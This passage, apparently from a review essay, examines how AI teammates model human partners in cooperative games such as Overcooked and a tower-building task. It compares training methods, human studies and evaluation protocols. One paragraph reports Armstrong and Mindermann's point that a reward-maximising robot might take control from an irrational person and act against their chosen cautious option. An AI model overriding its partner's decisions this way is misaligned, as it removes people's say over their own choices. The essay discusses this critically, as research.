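An AI teammate may make this inference or be the subject of it. A person who builds the unstable tower may have noticed that today's cups fit together better, and an AI that can explain the choice only by a taste for risk would miss this. If the AI takes a gamble, its partner may assume that it has better information and follow.

### When good predictions are enough

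A designer can reply that a robot does not need to know the builder's reasons if it only has to avoid the builder's cup. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction. The theorem is not a problem for such a robot, because if opposite goals produce identical behaviour in the builder, the robot should make the same reach in either case.

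This reply holds as long as the task, the payoffs and the partner's information stay close to those in the data, and the robot's goal is fixed in advance. In Overcooked, for example, both cooks earn the same known points, so the agent does not need to infer what counts as success.

Even when the goal is known, a robot can predict a builder's behaviour badly on a new task. Observing a builder at one set of payoffs shows only what their planner does with that reward function. The entropic and worst-half builders behave the same way at 20 and 105 points, but a robot that confuses them will reach for the wrong cup when the payoffs are a tenth as large. Armstrong and Mindermann list moving to new environments and outperforming people among the reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy. The designer can collect new data for each task, but the robot will predict badly until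 it has that data.

Predicting choices is also not enough when an agent has to decide whether to correct its partner. A robot that only predicts choices cannot tell the builder who follows cumulative prospect theory (CPT) from the one who has the odds wrong, and only the second needs correcting. In this example, though, the robot can tell both builders the odds, which takes little effort.

Taking over from the person is riskier. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot trying to maximise an irrational person's reward would often do best by taking control away from that person. Their framework has no term for a person's interest in deciding for themselves, so the robot has no reason to hold back. If the robot has also mistaken a cautious builder for a misinformed one, it might start the unstable tower on their behalf and lose them the 20 points they had chosen to keep.

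## Do these models predict teamwork with real people?

Researchers judge a model of human behavior by three standards, which are easy to confuse. They can check how closely the model matches people's actions. They can also train an agent with the model and measure the agent's score when it is paired with a human proxy, or when it is paired with real people.

Predicting people accurately does not guarantee good teamwork. In Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi tests, the clone that predicted people best was the worst partner for the human proxies. Results with proxies can differ from results with people. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' agent had no lead over its rivals with proxies but significantly outscored them with people. Some agents have also done well with people after training with partners that nobody designed to resemble humans.

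### Varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. These versions differed in skill and, because the 32 agents were trained separately, in their conventions. The FCP agent then trained with all 96 as frozen partners, so it had to adapt to them.

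The weaker partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups per game, across five layouts, for FCP and for two versions trained only with finished partners:

| Test partner | FCP | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

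The size of the pool does not explain the difference. FCP still delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy when its pool had only four self-play agents in three versions each.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a clone of human players (p < .001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047).

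This is a serious challenge to human models, but the clone-trained agent could have been stronger. Strouse and colleagues had five human games per layout to divide between the training clone and the proxy, while Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17. The FCP pool also shared at least one trait with people, since participants spent much of their time standing still, as untrained self-play agents often do and fully trained ones rarely do. The FCP result therefore shows that an agent can do without human data in this game, but not that resemblance to people is irrelevant.

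Later work suggests that human data can still help. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* tested agents with real people. Agents trained with partners from a generative model scored significantly higher than agents trained directly with the simulated pools, including FCP's. The best agent used human games to choose which partners to generate. However, the generative model could not make up for a gap in its training data. One pool never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the model trained on it, so the agents trained with either one did poorly with people.

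### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but changed the kitchen in every game, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). A convention such as "I use the left-hand pot" helps little when the pots keep moving, so training favours more general rules.

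In a small grid game, two players start on opposite sides and score when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed rule for who goes up and who goes down, which fails with an unfamiliar partner. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares move. CEC agents, which trained with random positions, scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play.

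The researchers compared CEC with FCP, self-play and E3T in Overcooked. E3T uses self-play with random actions mixed into the partner's behaviour, and a network that predicts the partner's actions. In cross-play on the five original layouts, CEC outscored all three, even though only the other three had trained on those layouts. On 100 new layouts, FCP and E3T scored zero.

The results with people were different. Eighty people played either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and E3T scored highest. CEC scored below E3T but significantly above FCP (p < .001). E3T had the advantage of training on the test layouts, so the comparison does not show that training on varied kitchens is less useful in general. However, a version of CEC with some extra training on the test layout also scored below E3T. E3T's random actions are a crude model of a clumsy partner, so the highest-scoring agent in this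 study did use some simulated error.

When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partner to CEC, the average cross-play score on the original layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suggest that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

### Do simulated rankings hold with people?

Four of the Overcooked studies tested agents both in simulation and with people:

| Study | Result in simulation | Result with people |
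|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained agent beat self-play | Same order, smaller gap |
| Strouse and colleagues | FCP first with all three kinds of partner | FCP first |
| Yu and colleagues, Counter Circuit | HSP about level with the best rivals | HSP first |
| Jha and colleagues | CEC ahead of E3T | E3T ahead of CEC |

In two of the four studies, the agent that did best with simulated partners also did best with people. Strouse and colleagues' simulated and human tests also agreed further down the ranking. In both, the clone-trained agent beat self-play, and FCP beat the version trained without weaker partners. A plausible explanation is that simulated partners can expose a brittle agent but are less reliable for choosing between good ones. Four studies are too few to establish this, especially as they used different simulated partners.

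The two tests in Jha and colleagues' study also covered different numbers of layouts, with five for cross-play and only two for people. Cross-play between agents trained by the same method can be misleading, because they might score well together just because they all happen to walk clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different methods, and their analysis still favoured CEC. The lander study planned by Simmons and colleagues should allow a more direct comparison.

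### Testing for rare failures

An average score can hide a failure that happens once in a hundred games. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write short tests for unusual cases. They placed an Overcooked agent in situations with an obvious correct response and recorded how often it succeeded. Some tested unusual states, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others tested unusual partners:

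- The agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and should move out of the way.
- The partner is standing in front of the onions, and the agent should take one from a counter instead.
- The partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over the partner's tasks.

Knott and colleagues trained agents with models that imitated people and with hand-written planners that had explicit human limits, such as pauses, a short planning horizon and Boltzmann errors. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planner with these limits reduced as far as possible passed 86% of the tests of unusual states and 95% of the tests of handling an unusual partner without memory. The tests were therefore passable, but the results are limited evidence about agents trained with newer methods.

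Training with the explicit limits did not generally help. Agents trained with the hand-written planners tended to do worse than agents trained with clones. Training with a population of clones worked better than training with a single clone, but a population of planners was usually no better than one planner and sometimes worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners varied too much for the agents to learn from them.

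Agents passed more tests when their practice games started from situations in human recordings, but their average scores with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. We do not know which measure better predicts teamwork with people. The researchers had tried human trials early on, but people's behaviour varied so much that the trials would have needed a very large sample.

### When both partners adapt

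Most of the simulated partners in these studies never learn from the agent, but people do, which can create problems as well as solve them. Suppose a person and a robot start making different salads. If each notices the clash and switches to the other's recipe, they clash again. A robot trained only with stubborn partners will always give way, which is the wrong habit with a person who also gives way.

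*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a version of Overcooked with three salads. The players cannot talk, and each must contribute an ingredient to the same salad. It trained the agents in levels, as in level-k reasoning. Level-0 players follow fixed, hand-designed policies, level-1 players learn to adapt to them, and the robot trains with level-1 players that have stopped learning.

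The researchers prove that this training rules out private codes under certain conditions. One is that a single policy can respond perfectly to every training partner, which may not be true if the robot has to lose points while it finds out which partner it has.

Level-1 players learned to wait and see what their partner would make. The robot then learned to choose a recipe before its partner, and did so in about 80% of games. Robots trained with other methods chose first in 23% to 46% of games, and often waited for a partner who was also waiting.

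In simulations with new level-1 partners, five existing designs succeeded in 35% to 56% of games with their original training and 68% to 92% with training in levels. NestRL's own design improved from 63% to 82%. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the design of the network. The comparison somewhat favours training in levels, because the researchers trained the test partners the same way as the robot's practice partners.

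Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest existing method in the simulations. They completed 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). These rates are close to the simulated 82% and 56%, but this comparison covers only two agents. The human study used the original version of PACE. In simulation, PACE did as well as NestRL once it had the same training, so the human results don't show how much of NestRL's advantage came from its training and how much from its network.

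Success with NestRL also rose over each round of five games, while success with PACE stayed flat, and the difference between the trends was significant (p = .008). Biswas and colleagues interpret this as the robot adapting to the person. But the rise doesn't show who adapted, because the person may also have learned to follow a robot that decides early.

### What a person can do and what they will do

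People also differ in what they can do. Someone who leaves a heavy box for a robot may be unable to lift it or may just prefer to carry something else. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer a partner's abilities from completed tasks and use those estimates in later tasks. Their method guesses a list of abilities, plans how a pair with those abilities would do the task, and keeps the guess if the plan resembles what happened. It then combines the guesses it kept.

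With simulated partners in a household task, the method found nearly all of the abilities within five tasks, but it worked less well with people. The researchers recorded 15 participants each playing 15 games of Overcooked with an AI assistant. In each game, they barred the participant from certain actions, such as handling vegetables, so the limits were imposed rather than natural differences in skill. The original method rarely produced a plan that resembled the person's play. A revised version compared each guess with many possible plans, which cut the average error for the three sets of restrictions from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39, and from 0.46 to 0.27.

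This is a clear improvement, but the remaining errors are large. The error appears to be the share of the ten abilities that the method gets wrong. If so, assuming that the participant could do everything would give an error of 0.30 for two of the three sets, because each removed three abilities. The revised estimates, with errors of 0.29 and 0.27, are barely better. The researchers also made these estimates from recordings, so they did not test whether the estimates help a live team.

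Even a correct list of a person's abilities does not predict what they will do. In simulated Overcooked games, better estimates of the partner's abilities stopped the AI from assigning tasks the partner could not do. But for two of the three types of partner, better estimates hardly reduced how often the partner had to correct the AI, because there were several good ways to do the task. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modelling preferences as well as abilities.

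Abilities can also change as a person practises or gets tired. Tisnikar and colleagues mention earlier systems that estimate a worker's attentiveness and fatigue, but those systems have a central scheduler that decides what everyone does, and an AI teammate cannot assume it has that control. Trust can change too. In Smith and Zhang's experiment, people found a robot less trustworthy when its policy did not suit their attitude to risk. A person who loses trust may start doing the robot's share of the work, and a fixed partner model will not predict that change.

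Short experiments are poorly suited to measuring these effects. Strouse and colleagues' participants spent one minute with an agent before moving on to another. This tests first encounters well, but leaves little time for the partners to get used to each other.

### The preferred teammate and the best score

People do not always prefer the agent they score highest with. Jha and colleagues asked participants to rate each agent in seven ways, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. Participants rated CEC higher than E3T even though they scored lower with it, and they rated the version with extra training significantly higher than E3T (p < .01). The answers to the seven questions were closely related, so they largely reflect one overall impression.

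CEC agents collided with people less often and were better at getting out of their way. Jha and colleagues suggest that this made the agents pleasant to work with but sometimes lowered the score. Adapting to a person can also lower the score if the person has chosen a poor strategy.

Strouse and colleagues found a similar difference between two less successful agents. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the population-trained agent, but they significantly preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003). One participant complained of partners who "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way", and the score doesn't measure whether the person had to do all the adjusting.

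Biswas and colleagues warn that an agent can score well with many partners while ignoring them, citing among others a 2025 paper by Biswas, Palod and co-authors, *Who is helping whom?*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cooks eight soups alone and a person cooks four alone. If they make 12 together, they may have worked separately. If they make 15, they have probably helped each other. If they make nine, they have probably got in each other's way, even though they made more than either could alone. The three-salad game avoids part of this problem because neither player can finish a salad without the other.

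Ratings also have weaknesses. People may like a partner that lets them do what they want, even when the team would do better with a different plan. They may also overlook a real gain, as in the robot tower study, where people worked faster with one robot but did not significantly prefer it. A designer needs both measures and should decide in advance which matters more. In an emergency, saving a few seconds may matter more than avoiding some irritation, but at home, people may stop using a robot that annoys them.

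### A test protocol

A designer who wants to know whether a model of human bias improves teamwork can combine the strengths of these studies. The tower task provides an example, with a robot that uses cumulative prospect theory (CPT):

1. Build a matched baseline without the bias. Give both robots the same network, training time and number of practice partners. In the baseline's human model, set the CPT exponents and loss aversion to 1, use the true probabilities and refit the rationality coefficient. Include another robot that always expects the stable tower, to check whether a simple rule would do as well.
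2. Test the robots with people whose choices played no part in fitting the models. Report the accuracy of the predictions, the scores with proxies and the scores with people separately. Decide beforehand which games to exclude, because leaving out uncooperative players changed the significance of one of Carroll and colleagues' results. Recruit enough people, too. If the true effect were as large as the one in the NestRL study, a test in which everyone plays with both robots would need about 36 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.
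3. Change the task. For instance, raise the prize for the unstable tower from 105 points to 200 without refitting the models. CPT parameters that fit the original choices equally well can disagree widely at the new prize.
4. Fit the model to each person's early choices and predict their later ones. Compare these predictions with those of a model fitted to the whole group. If the personal model does no better, the robot has learned nothing useful about that individual.
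5. Measure adaptation by keeping each pair together for several rounds. Compare a robot that updates its model of the person with an otherwise identical one that does not. If scores rise equally with both, the person is probably doing the learning. Record each partner's score alone as well, and ask people which robot they prefer.

If the CPT robot beats the matched baseline but only ties with the robot that always expects the stable tower, predicting the right tower has helped the team, but the robot did not need CPT to do this. If most people switch to the unstable tower at 200 points and the CPT robot anticipates this, the designer has better evidence that the model describes how people weigh risk. If the robot predicts the switch but the team works no faster, the model meets the first standard but not the last.
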